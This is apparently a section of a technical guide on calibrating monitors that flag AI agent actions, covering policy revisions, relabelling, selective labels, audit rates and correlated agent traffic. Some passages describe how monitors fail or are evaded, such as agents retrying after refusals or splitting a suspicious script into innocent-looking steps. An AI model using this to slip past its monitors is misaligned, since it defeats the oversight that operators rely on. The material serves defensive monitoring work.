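The 199 calibration tasks have stayed harmless under every revision so far. Now suppose the company's legal department bans agents from using another project's access token, even a shared test token. The build task becomes a violation, and so do 20 of the 199 calibration tasks. The agents' behavior and the detectors' scores haven't changed, but about a tenth of the scores in the harmless calibration set now belong to violations.

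### Same actions, different labels

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built around this kind of change. Its 50,000 posts come from the Chinese social network RedNote, and expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. The researchers then added four exemptions to the policy, such as one for posts that only give legal information. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, whose text and images stayed the same.

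The researchers tested several moderation systems under both policies. One was a language model given similar past posts as examples, which kept their old labels after the policy changed. Averaged over the four risk levels, its precision (the share of posts assigned to a level that belonged there) and recall (the share of posts belonging at a level that were assigned to it) both fell from about 65% to 54%.

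A common repair for outdated data is to reweight it. If database migrations have become twice as common, each old migration counts double. The weight for an input *x* is

w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was then)

Reweighting the calibration set assumes that each input keeps its label. When only the definition of a violation changes, every kind of task is as common as before, so every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect.

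Changing the definition changes which tasks count as harmless, and reweighting the calibration set cannot correct for this without relabelling. If the definition becomes stricter, the correct weights are zero for the newly banned tasks and equal for all the others, so finding the weights requires relabelling the tasks to identify the newly banned ones. If the definition becomes looser, the newly permitted tasks belong in the harmless group but are missing from the calibration set, and no weighting of the 199 tasks can make up for their absence.

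### What happens at the old threshold

The monitor keeps running while the company relabels the calibration set, which may take weeks. How far its error rates can change depends on whether the definition became stricter or looser.

Take 1,000 harmless tasks, of which the monitor flags 50, a false-alarm rate *a* of 5%. A stricter definition turns 100 of them into violations, a share *e* of 10%. In the worst case all 50 flagged tasks are among the 900 that remain harmless, and the rate is 50/900, or 5.6%. In general it is at most

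a / (1 − e)

It could also fall to zero if all 50 flagged tasks are newly banned. It is more likely to fall than rise when the newly banned tasks already scored higher than average.

For a looser definition, take 900 tasks that were harmless all along, of which the monitor flags 45, and add 100 newly permitted ones. They make up a share *e* of 10% of the new harmless group. If the monitor flags all 100, there are 145 false alarms in 1,000 tasks, or 14.5%. The general limit is

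(1 − e)a + e

This worst case is fairly realistic, because the company chose its detectors to catch the tasks it now permits. If the monitor flags 80% of those tasks, the rate is 12.5%.

The bound from Bista and colleagues for shifted traffic is 15% for both revisions, because each changes a tenth of the harmless group. If the revision is known to be a tightening, the limit falls to 5.6%.

The asymmetry reverses for the miss rate. A stricter definition counts more tasks as violations, and the monitor may miss all the added ones because nobody designed the detectors for them. A looser definition only removes tasks from the set of violations. In what follows, *m* is the share of violations that the monitor misses under the old definition. For a stricter definition, *f* is the share of violations under the new definition that the revision added. For a looser one, *f* is the share of violations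 under the old definition that the revision removed.

| Revision | False-alarm rate at the old threshold | Example, a = 5%, e = 10% | Miss rate at the old threshold | Example, m = 10%, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter definition | at most a/(1 − e) | 5.6% | at most (1 − f)m + f | 19% |
| Looser definition | at most (1 − e)a + e | 14.5% | at most m/(1 − f) | 11.1% |

If a company has used labelled violations to certify a limit on misses, that limit may no longer hold after the rules are tightened. Loosening the rules can instead invalidate a limit on false alarms.

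The example uses 10% throughout, but *e* and *f* are shares of groups that can differ greatly in size. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tasks are violations and the monitor misses 10 of them. A stricter definition then reclassifies 100 of the 9,900 harmless tasks as violations. The false-alarm rate can rise only from 5% to 5.05%, but the number of violations doubles, and if the monitor misses all the new ones, the miss rate rises from 10% to 55%. A slightly stricter definition can therefore greatly increase the miss rate while the alarm count looks normal.

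Loosening the definition can do less harm when violations are rare. If the same company starts permitting half of the 100 tasks it had counted as violations, its false-alarm rate can rise to only about 5.5%. A loosening can produce an *e* of 10% only if the old definition counted at least 10% of all tasks as violations. A ban on every upload outside the repository might do that.

### Relabelling the tasks that changed

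After the token ban, the company can delete the 20 newly banned tasks from its calibration set. The other 179 are still exchangeable with new harmless tasks, because the new definition applies to each task separately. The rank formula gives 180 × 0.95 = 171, so the new threshold is the 171st smallest of the 179 scores, with eight above it. If seven of the nine scores above the old threshold of 0.62 came from tasks with borrowed tokens, only two harmless scores remain above it. The company can then lower the threshold until eight are above it, so the monitor can catch more violations.

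When the new definition is looser, tasks that used to count as violations have to be added to the harmless set. Suppose the reviewers' random sample also contained 22 violations, all scoring above 0.62, and the new definition permits every one. The harmless set grows to 221 tasks, and 31 of them (14%) score above the old threshold. The new threshold is the 211th score. The company can make this change only if it kept the violations from the random sample. Violations it knows about only from flags must be left out for the same reason the build task was, and tasks that were never labeled can't help.

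Reviewers can reread 199 tasks by hand. For larger collections, *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes relabelling old data after a guideline changes as often impractical. But the old and new definitions agree on most tasks, and reviewers need to reread only the tasks on which the definitions might differ. If the revision only tightens the definition, every old violation is still a violation, so reviewers can skip those. For the token ban, they could narrow the rest by searching the logs for every task in which an agent read credentials outside its own project.

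Where a text search is too crude, a language model can label everything under both definitions, and people can review the items whose labels differ. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, did this to build training data for a content-labelling model. They had an automated labeller apply two wordings of one policy to the same content, then reviewed only the mismatches by hand. They rewrote the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9. Then they wrote deliberately contradictory policies, in five degrees of strictness and with small changes such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. For the small changes, they relabelled the same content automatically under each version and reviewed the differences.

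This saves a lot of reading, but nobody will notice if the automated labeller makes the same mistake under both definitions. The company should therefore have people check a random sample of the items it set aside. If they check 100 and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the set-aside labels are wrong.

The formulas for the old threshold also show how much the remaining errors can raise the false alarm rate. If 3% of the supposedly harmless tasks are really violations under a stricter definition, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate gives at most 5.2%. If a looser definition has made 3% of the new harmless group permissible and the company overlooked all of them, the rate can reach 7.9%. The company therefore needs to check a larger sample after loosening the definition, and to draw it from the old violations.

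Overlooked violations in the harmless set raise the miss rate more. Lu and colleagues add a batch of logged posts to their system's library if a reviewer agrees with at least 95% of a sample of its labels. If 5% of the labels in a calibration set of 199 tasks were wrong, about ten tasks would be mislabeled. Only nine scores are above the threshold, so if all ten were high-scoring violations, they alone would determine the threshold.

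*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set that the company's specialists relabel under each new policy, keeping the old labels. A chart of how many items moved from each old label to each new one shows the policy team the effect of a revision before any enforcement changes. Pinterest then judges its human reviewers and language models against the new labels only. Every label belongs to a fixed version of the policy, so nobody can mix labels from different versions by accident.

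In the company's random sample, the share of harmless tasks whose label changed estimates *e*. Pinterest couldn't estimate *e* this way from its reference set, because it deliberately included extra rare and borderline content, which a revision is especially likely to affect. For the same reason, a set like Pinterest's is good for testing whether reviewers understand a new rule but unsuitable for setting a conformal threshold.

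Lu and colleagues show how much performance a complete set of new labels can recover. Their system, CaseLaw, finds the 16 posts most similar to a new post in a library of 40,000 past posts, and those that are similar enough vote for their current labels. The researchers applied the exemptions by updating the affected cases without changing the models. Average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9% and recall from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12 points on both. The comparison leaves out the work of finding the affected cases, since moderators had marked every post in the dataset for exemptions.

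For each case, Lu and colleagues set a separate cutoff for "similar enough", using posts labelled under the policy in force. A relabelled case may therefore need a new cutoff, just as the company's relabelled tasks need a new threshold.

### Detectors that take the policy as input

Detectors that read the definition as text, like the monitor in Claude Code, seem to avoid these problems, because the next verdict after an edit should follow the new rule. Several studies from 2026 test whether it does, using conversations and images.

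Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) took conversations that violated a clause in a list of rules, deleted only that clause, and ran the detector again. Each conversation was now permitted, so the verdict should have changed to safe. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model; a version of it that reasons in writing before answering; and DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply rules supplied by the user.

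Deleting a clause loosens the rules, so a verdict that doesn't change when it should is a false alarm on a newly permitted item. The test therefore gives a flag rate for newly permitted tasks, which the worst case above put at 100%. The last column applies each model's rate to the company's example, where newly permitted tasks are 10% of the harmless group and the false-alarm rate on the others stays at 5%.

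| Detector | Verdict flipped to safe | Still flagged | False-alarm rate in the company's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 82% | 18% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 36% | 8.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 64% | 10.9% |

The specialised model did worst. Li and colleagues think its training weakened its ability to read rules, although a single specialised model is weak evidence for that. They also shuffled the order of the rules, which doesn't change what the rules forbid, and DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

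Their own model, LPG, must cite the number of the violated clause, and it was trained on lists of rules that varied between examples. On a benchmark that included shuffled lists and deleted clauses, it was right 72.2% of the time, slightly more often than DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide a detector's failure to adapt when the policy changes. Suppose a test shows every image twice, once under a policy that permits it and once under a policy that blocks it. A detector that ignores the policy and always blocks gets half the answers right and has an F1 score of 67%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a paired score. Each pair tests the same image and the same kind of risk under two policies that call for opposite verdicts, and it counts as correct only if the detector gets both right. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies.

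| Detector | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same F1 score, but GPT-5.4 handles a policy change far better. The general-purpose models in the table are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on matched pairs and penalized it whenever its "unsafe" score under the blocking policy was not clearly higher than under the permitting one. Without that penalty, its F1 score was 59.2.

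In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) also train a detector on the same content under edited rules. They widen a rule, narrow it or add an exemption, then relabel the content to match the edited text. On content that a new rule had made unsafe, the detector was right 57% of the time, compared with 38% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. On content that had become safe, it was right 72% of the time, slightly below the general model's 74%. The training therefore helped with new bans but not with lifted ones. The detector still passed 43% of newly banned content. If half of the company's violations are newly banned, as in the 10,000-task example, those misses alone put the overall miss rate above 20%.

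The same weakness affects language models used for relabelling. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, and under paraphrases that left a definition's requirements unchanged. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. For every concept and model, the switch changed more labels than the paraphrase, so the models did respond to what the definitions required. But some of the disagreements a company finds between its old and new definitions will come from wording alone. It can estimate how many by also relabelling the texts under a paraphrase of the old definition.

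One comparison used a real revision by the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States and changed its definition between 2021 and 2024. Under the newer definition, the share of texts that the models labelled as protests fell by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

The 61.0% came from one model labelling short claims as fake news or not, and Mamaev and colleagues warn against reading it as an effect on individual texts. A definition may depend on facts about the outlet that published a claim, which a single sentence doesn't contain. Under most of the definitions, the model gave nearly every claim the same label. Logs can also lack the facts a definition depends on. If a new rule bans uploads to public repositories and the old log holds only an address, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the repository was public at the time. When a rule is tightened in this way,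 the company should leave the undecidable tasks in the harmless set. By the a/(1 − e) bound, a few hidden violations there hardly affect the false-alarm limit, though they may raise the miss rate. Dropping harmless tasks that happen to score high could push the false-alarm rate above the limit.

### Correct verdicts and the old threshold

Even if a detector passes all these tests and gives the correct verdict on every task under the new text, the company can't assume that its old threshold is still right. A verdict depends on which side of the detector's own cutoff (often a probability of 0.5) a task's score falls, but the company's threshold depends on how the scores of harmless tasks are spread out.

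If every harmless task scores below 0.5 and every violation scores above it, a threshold of 0.62 causes no false alarms but misses any violation between 0.5 and 0.62. A threshold of 0.30 catches every violation but flags every harmless task between 0.30 and 0.5, and correct verdicts don't show how many of those there are.

The policy text is also part of the detector's input, so editing it can change the score of any task, even one unrelated to the edit. The effects of shuffling and paraphrasing make this a practical concern. The company can relabel only the tasks whose labels the revision might change, but it has to rescore the whole calibration set under the final text before ranking the scores again.

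Recalibration returns the false alarm rate to 5% even if the detector applies the new rules badly, because the conformal guarantee does not depend on the detector's accuracy. If the detector still gives high scores to newly permitted tasks, those scores enter the harmless set and raise the threshold. The detector's failure to adapt then causes missed violations instead of extra false alarms.

As with PrefixGuard, this remedy fails if the scores have too few distinct levels. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE to output only 0 or 1. If such a detector outputs 1 for ten or more of the company's 199 harmless tasks, the threshold is 1 and the monitor flags nothing. The probability behind the answer gives a finer score. Bai and colleagues calculate one by dividing the probability of the detector's chosen answer by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". A monitor can instead divide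 the probability of "unsafe" by the same total, and the company can rank the result like any other score.

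## Outcomes that the earlier rules kept from being recorded

Relabelling works only for tasks that somebody has reviewed or still can review. The company in the running example drew its 199 tasks at random, so the old threshold had little effect on which ones got a label. Relabelling helps less when most of a monitor's labels come from flags, because reviewers mostly saw the tasks that the old rules flagged.

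Suppose a second company's monitor flags single actions, with a threshold of 0.8. Reviewers read everything above the threshold and audit a random 2% of everything below it. The company now wants to lower the threshold to 0.6. Last month's log looks like this:

| Score | Actions | Reviewed | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Below 0.6 | 48,800 | 976 | 0 |

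Actions above 0.8 make up 17% of the company's 1,196 labelled actions but only 0.4% of its traffic. If the company treats the labelled actions as ordinary traffic, its estimates will be badly wrong. It will conclude that the old threshold missed 1 violation in 61, or 1.6%, and that the new one will flag 14% of harmless actions.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem *selective labels* in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. A similar problem in medicine is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing, the original test can look more or less accurate than it is.

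### Lowering and raising the threshold

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 will flag another 1,000 actions a month, and the company has labels for only 20 of them. But those actions did run, so if the company kept the transcripts, its reviewers can read more of them.

Before raising the threshold to 0.9, the company can count the violations it would start to let through, because reviewers have already read every action between 0.8 and 0.9. But if the monitor blocked those actions, the reviewers judged commands that never ran. They could see that a script would delete a folder, but perhaps not whether anything in the folder mattered or what the agent would have done next. To find out, the company could run some of the blocked actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, although a sandbox may lack the real data that made an action dangerous.

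Raising the threshold also makes it harder to judge later whether to lower it again. Reviewers will see only 2% of new actions scoring between 0.8 and 0.9, so if the company considers going back to 0.8, it will have far fewer recent labels than it had for the original decision.

### Weighting the reviewed actions

The usual correction is *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each reviewed action 1/*p* times, where *p* is the probability that it would be reviewed. Each violation then adds 1/*p* to the total with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so it adds one on average.

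Every action above 0.8 was reviewed, so each counts once. Audited actions had a 2% chance of being selected, so each counts 50 times. The one violation found between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore counts as 50, which brings the estimated total to 110.

| | Labelled actions, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at 0.8 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| False-alarm rate at 0.6 | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| Miss rate at 0.8 | 1.6% | 45% |

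The weighted figures are right on average, but some of them are very imprecise. If reviews are independent, the variance of the estimated number of violations is

Σ (1 − p) / p

summed over all the violations, including those that nobody found. At a 2% audit rate, each unflagged violation adds 49. If there really are 50 between 0.6 and 0.8, the standard deviation is √(50 × 49), or 49.5, which is about as large as the estimate itself.

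With one violation in 20 audits, the exact 95% interval for the violation rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. At the bottom of that range, lowering the threshold would catch one more violation a month and add 999 false alarms. At the top, it would catch about 250 more violations. The company should keep the threshold in the first case and lower it in the second, so it can't decide based on the estimate of 50.

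The 980 unread transcripts are still on file. If reviewers read another 80, chosen at random, and find four more violations, the interval narrows to between 1.6% and 11.3%. This would take only a few hours, so it would be foolish to change the threshold without doing it.

The audit of low scores has a similar problem. It found no violations in 976 actions, but that is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a violation rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 48,800 actions would include about 150 violations, more than the estimated total for everything above 0.6, so the company can't claim that the new threshold catches nearly all violations.

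Weighting also requires every relevant action to have had some chance of review. If the company had audited nothing below 0.8, it would have no labelled actions in that range to give extra weight to, and the estimate would omit the whole range without warning. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, discuss why standard corrections for selection bias often fail on selective labels, even when the decision-makers used no information missing from the data. One of their suggestions is to draw on decisions that experts make consistently. This is riskier for a monitor, which blocks the same kind of action every time because it applies one threshold, not because several people independently agreed.

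The company must also know the probability of review or be able to estimate it from the log. Analysts might, for example, pull extra cases for review because of something they heard from a colleague. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the person selecting cases has information missing from the data, the data may narrow an error rate only to a range. A random audit avoids this problem because the company sets the probability itself and can log it.

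### Updating a threshold from partial feedback

Selective labels do even more damage when the monitor adjusts its own threshold. Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 5%. The threshold rises by 0.95 of a step after each false alarm and falls by 0.05 of a step after each harmless task that the monitor doesn't flag. Over 1,000 harmless tasks with exactly 50 false alarms, the rises and falls each total 47.5 steps, so the threshold ends where it started.

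Suppose reviewers label all 50 flagged tasks but only 19 (2%) of the other 950. The decreases in the threshold then add up to less than one step. The threshold rises by about 46.5 steps overall, even though the false-alarm rate was on target, and the monitor will start to miss more violations.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, correct for this by dividing each step by the probability of seeing the label. Each of the 19 audited tasks then lowers the threshold by 2.5 steps, so the rises and falls cancel again. They developed the method for robots that learn from occasional human corrections. It keeps the long-run error rate on target without assuming exchangeable data, but its steps are large when labels are rare. On stock prices with 10% of the outcomes visible, a large base step produced much wider prediction intervals than the same update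 without the division. With smaller steps, the intervals were tight and still reached the desired coverage.

A running threshold provides information about the settings it has used, but a company revising its rules also wants to know about settings it hasn't used. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a more useful design for this. For each input, the method randomly chooses either to output a prediction set (a list of labels meant to include the right one) or to request the true label. It gets no feedback on whether the sets it outputs are correct, but each label it requests shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input, including thresholds it has never deployed.

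The method requests labels for a T^(−1/3) share of *T* inputs. If *m* is the number of candidate thresholds and β is a level that the user picks, the expected share of inputs that get a correct set is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3)

For a million inputs and 21 thresholds, this means requesting about 10,000 labels and accepting a shortfall of up to 4.5 percentage points. For the second company's 50,000 actions a month, the shortfall could be 12 points, which is too much for most purposes. Actual results can be much better than the bound. Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe and 13 unsafe categories, including 6,404 prompts rewritten in an adversarial style. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method achieved similar coverage to a standard method that used every label, and its prediction sets were only somewhat larger.

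In both of these methods, the chance of seeing a label can be set separately from the decision being judged. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) covers a case where the two are linked. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on how many interactions an agent will need to complete a task. Checking the bound means running the agent that far, and the budget doesn't allow this for every task. In the paper's experiments, PROBE picks a probability for each task, runs the agent up to the bound with that probability, and otherwise doesn't run it at all. Past errors affect the bound, and because a higher bound takes more interactions to check, the bound affects the probability. The probability then affects which errors PROBE sees next.

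Weighting still works because PROBE sets each probability and keeps it at or above a fixed minimum. If a monitor always blocks actions that score above its threshold, the chance of observing what those actions would have done is zero, so weighting can't correct for the missing outcomes.

A higher floor also tightens PROBE's guarantee, which includes an allowance for the randomness of weighted feedback. At 95% confidence over 100,000 tasks, that allowance is 5.5 percentage points with a floor of 2% and 2.4 points with a floor of 10%.

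Weighting alone met the 90% coverage target in tests, but the bounds were far too loose. PROBE therefore fills in an estimated error probability for each unrecorded outcome, then uses the recorded outcomes to correct the estimates. The correction averages out to zero, so a bad estimate adds noise but not bias. On software-engineering and document-retrieval tasks, coverage was closer to 90% and the bounds were tighter than with weighting alone.

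The second company can use the same idea by having a language model label all 1,000 actions between 0.6 and 0.8, then correcting the model's count of violations with the 20 audits. Each audited violation that the model missed adds 50 to the count, and each audited harmless action that it labeled a violation subtracts 50. Only the model's mistakes contribute to the variance, so if it mislabels 10 of the 1,000 actions, the standard deviation is 22 instead of 49.5. This requires that the company didn't tune the model on those 20 audits. The audits also can't confirm that the model is this accurate, because finding no mistakes in 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

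### When agents respond to the threshold

Skalse and colleagues allow any sequence of inputs, even a hostile one, as long as it is fixed in advance. An agent that tries another route after a refusal breaks this assumption, and so do users who learn which requests get through. The traffic the company will see at 0.6 then differs from the traffic it logged at 0.8, and correctly labeling all the old traffic wouldn't fix that.

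*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. The common response is to retrain the model repeatedly as the data change. Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the model's predictions affect the data.

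Take a monitor that lets agents retry after a refusal, which tends to raise the scores of harmless tasks. A lower threshold means more retries, so recalibrating on the new traffic gives a higher one. Suppose that every 0.10 drop in the threshold raises the next recalibrated one by 0.05, and that 0.60 is the value at which recalibration changes nothing. Starting from 0.80, the thresholds are

0.80, 0.50, 0.65, 0.575, 0.6125, …

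and they close in on 0.60. If the response is as large as the change that caused it, they never settle:

0.80, 0.40, 0.80, 0.40, …

Repeated recalibration converges from any starting threshold if changing the threshold shifts the next recalibrated value by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models that are retrained to minimize a loss. Let ε be how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ the least curvature that the loss has. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

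ε < γ / β

If any of these conditions fails, it may not converge. A conformal threshold is a percentile, and the loss that a percentile minimizes has corners and straight stretches, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The company can check the response itself by comparing successive recalibrations. If the changes aren't shrinking and are larger than sampling error would explain, another round is unlikely to help.

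Traffic that doesn't react to the deployed model makes retraining more stable. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model the data as a mixture of a part that reacts to the model and a part that doesn't. If the part that doesn't react always makes up at least half of the data, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity in the rest. For a coding monitor, scheduled builds that never retry could be the part that doesn't react. But if that part changes for other reasons, the stable point also moves, and retraining has to keep tracking it.

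A threshold can stabilize and still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it produces. Something similar could happen to a monitor if agents learn to split a suspicious script into small, innocent-looking steps. Scores would then fall for both harmless tasks and violations. Recalibration would lower the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back up to 5%, but the monitor might still miss most violations because their scores would be too similar to those of harmless tasks.

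### Moving the threshold in small steps

If the company doesn't know how its agents will respond, it can avoid a large jump. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a setting so cautious that the error in question can't occur. For a limit on false alarms, that means flagging nothing; for a limit on missed violations, it means flagging everything. They collect data under the current setting and use it to judge a slightly bolder one. The new setting is acceptable if

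observed error + sampling allowance + τ × (size of the step) ≤ limit

The last term accounts for the response. The user chooses τ, which must be at least the true rate at which changing the setting can shift the error.

Suppose the limit on false alarms is 10%, the current threshold is 0.80, the sampling allowance is 2 points, and τ is 0.3. On current traffic, a threshold of 0.70 would flag 4% of harmless actions. Adding 2 points for sampling and 3 for the response gives 9%, so the company can move to 0.70. A threshold of 0.65 would flag 5%, and adding 2 points for sampling and 4.5 for the response gives 11.5%, which is over the limit. After moving to 0.70, the company collects new data and tries again. It stops when the next permitted step is too small to be worth taking.

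If τ is large enough and the loss changes smoothly with the setting, every setting along the way stays within the limit with the chosen confidence, and the last one comes close to it. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on credit applications, with simulated applicants who could lower their estimated risk by 0.3 when that was enough for automatic approval. The method controlled the risk when τ was large enough, and larger values took more steps. It also worked for some values of τ below the minimum they estimated, but a company can't rely on this, because the true sensitivity isn't known beforehand and the guarantee doesn't hold if it is higher than τ.

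The method also assumes that each round's data are labeled, regardless of how cases were handled under the current setting. A company moving from 0.80 to 0.70 needs labels for cases that score between those two values in traffic produced at 0.80. Its reviewers rarely see these cases, so the company needs random audits to take the steps at all.

### Keeping an audit across revisions

Suppose the second company keeps its 2% audit running through every revision. It samples actions at random, regardless of the current threshold, and logs each action's probability of being sampled. Every action that runs then has a known, positive chance of getting a label. When someone proposes a new threshold, or a new way to combine detectors whose outputs the company has logged, the company can estimate the error rates from labels it already has.

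The 2% audit takes a lot of reviewer time. At 50,000 actions a month, it requires 996 reviews, about five times as many as the flags produce. The table assumes that each review takes two minutes and that 50 violations score between 0.6 and 0.8.

| Audit rate below 0.8 | Reviews per month | Reviewer hours | Standard deviation of the estimate of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 498 | 17 | 70 |
| 2% | 996 | 33 | 49 |
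| 5% | 2,490 | 83 | 31 |
| 10% | 4,980 | 166 | 21 |

The company can use the same review hours better if it has some idea which thresholds it might want next. Auditing 10% of the actions between 0.6 and 0.8 and 1% of those below takes 588 reviews and reduces the standard deviation for the upper range to 21. But the company then learns less about low scores, where a month of audits without a violation would only rule out totals above about 300, compared with 150 before. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) gives a formal method for choosing which cases to label within a budget, with a guarantee that holds at all times. Skalse and colleagues prove that adaptive choices can't improve on a fixed random rate against a worst-case stream, so the benefit depends on real patterns in the traffic. The company should audit every range at some rate above zero, because it can't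 evaluate a future threshold in a range it doesn't audit.

Auditing an action after it has run doesn't prevent harm, and holding actions for review delays harmless work. Auditing permitted actions also doesn't show what blocked actions would have done. To learn this, the company could let through a small random share of flagged actions whose worst outcome it can reverse, such as edits to a temporary branch. It should test an upload of customer data only in a sandbox, if at all.

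Audits give more precise estimates as they accumulate. After a year of auditing at 2%, the company would have about 240 labels for scores between 0.6 and 0.8. If 12 are violations, the 95% interval for the violation rate is about 2.6% to 8.6%, compared with 0.1% to 25% after one month. The company can pool the months only if the traffic stayed the same and it has relabelled any audits that a new definition affects. If agents changed their behavior after a revision, the earlier audits no longer represent current traffic, and the count has to start again. The company can detect such a change by comparing audits from before and after the revision, but only if it was already running audits before anyone planned to change the rules.

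## Agent traffic that is not exchangeable

A random audit supplies fresh labels, but a threshold based on them still assumes that the next harmless task is exchangeable with those already labeled. Agent traffic can break that assumption even when the rules stay the same. Actions within a task depend on each other, agents retry what failed, copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time, and the mix of work changes from month to month.

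### Choosing the alarm unit

A 5% false-alarm rate per action becomes about 40% per ten-action task only if the actions are independent, and they rarely are. An agent that has opened the wrong configuration file will probably use what it found there, so suspicious actions tend to occur together.

The 40% could therefore be wrong in either direction. If all ten actions set off the alarm together or not at all, the rate per task is 5%. If no two alarms ever occur in the same task, it is 50%. For *n* actions that each have a false-alarm rate *p*, Gao gives the full range as

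p ≤ false-alarm rate per task ≤ min(1, np)

and shows that both ends can occur. More data on single actions won't narrow this range, because the missing information is how the actions go together. The company avoids the problem by giving each task one score, the highest among its actions, and calibrating on those. However the actions depend on each other, the task still has only one place in the ranking.

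Retries also raise the question of what to count as one unit. Suppose a build fails and the agent restarts it twice. If the log records three tasks, the calibration set may contain three near-copies of the same work. If a reviewer would look at all three attempts in one sitting, it makes more sense to count them as one unit and use the highest score. The highest score tends to rise with the number of attempts, so a threshold calibrated on groups of three doesn't carry over to groups of ten.

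Gao measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. Each case had ten recorded attempts, and Gao recalibrated the threshold for units of one, three, five and ten attempts. With a 5% false-alarm target, a monitor that read only the text detected 36% of the cases with an unsafe attempt when a unit was one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. One likely reason for the drop is that the threshold rises as each case gets more harmless attempts. The 36% comes from only 14 cases. At a 10% target, the same monitor's detection rate for single attempts ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

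### Tasks that err together

Different tasks can also depend on each other. Suppose the company starts 20 copies of one model on similar tickets with the same instructions. If a shared package server goes down, many of them may try the same odd workaround, and the monitor will give them all high scores.

The strength of this effect depends on the workload, and the company would have to measure it by labeling several tasks from the same group. For example, if the false-alarm rate is 5% and false alarms on any two harmless tasks in a group have a correlation of 0.3, then when one of these tasks sets off a false alarm, each of the others has a 33.5% chance of doing so.

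Survey statisticians measure the lost information with the *design effect*, which for groups of *m* tasks with correlation *r* is

1 + (m − 1)r

The variance of the number of false alarms in one group is the sum of *m* terms for the tasks themselves and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for pairs of tasks. Each pair term is *r* times as large as a task's own term, so the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent tasks.

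For groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the company's 199 tasks provide about as much information about its false-alarm rate as 30 independent tasks would. The standard deviation of the long-run rate around its 5% target grows from 1.5 percentage points to about 4. Gao's stricter requirement needs 59 independent tasks at this target, well above 30.

Even the average guarantee can fail. In the extreme case, all tasks in a group get the same score, and the 199 tasks come from only ten groups. The 190th smallest score then belongs to the highest-scoring group, so a task from a new group sets off the alarm whenever its group outscores all ten old ones. The chance of that is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, nearly twice the 5% false-alarm rate the company expects.

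Keeping one random task per group would restore independence if the groups are similar in size, but it would leave only ten tasks, and a 5% target needs at least 19. The company would learn far more by planning the audit around the groups and reviewing one task from each of 199 groups, which takes about as many reviews as labeling 20 tasks from each of ten.

### False-alarm targets on four benchmarks

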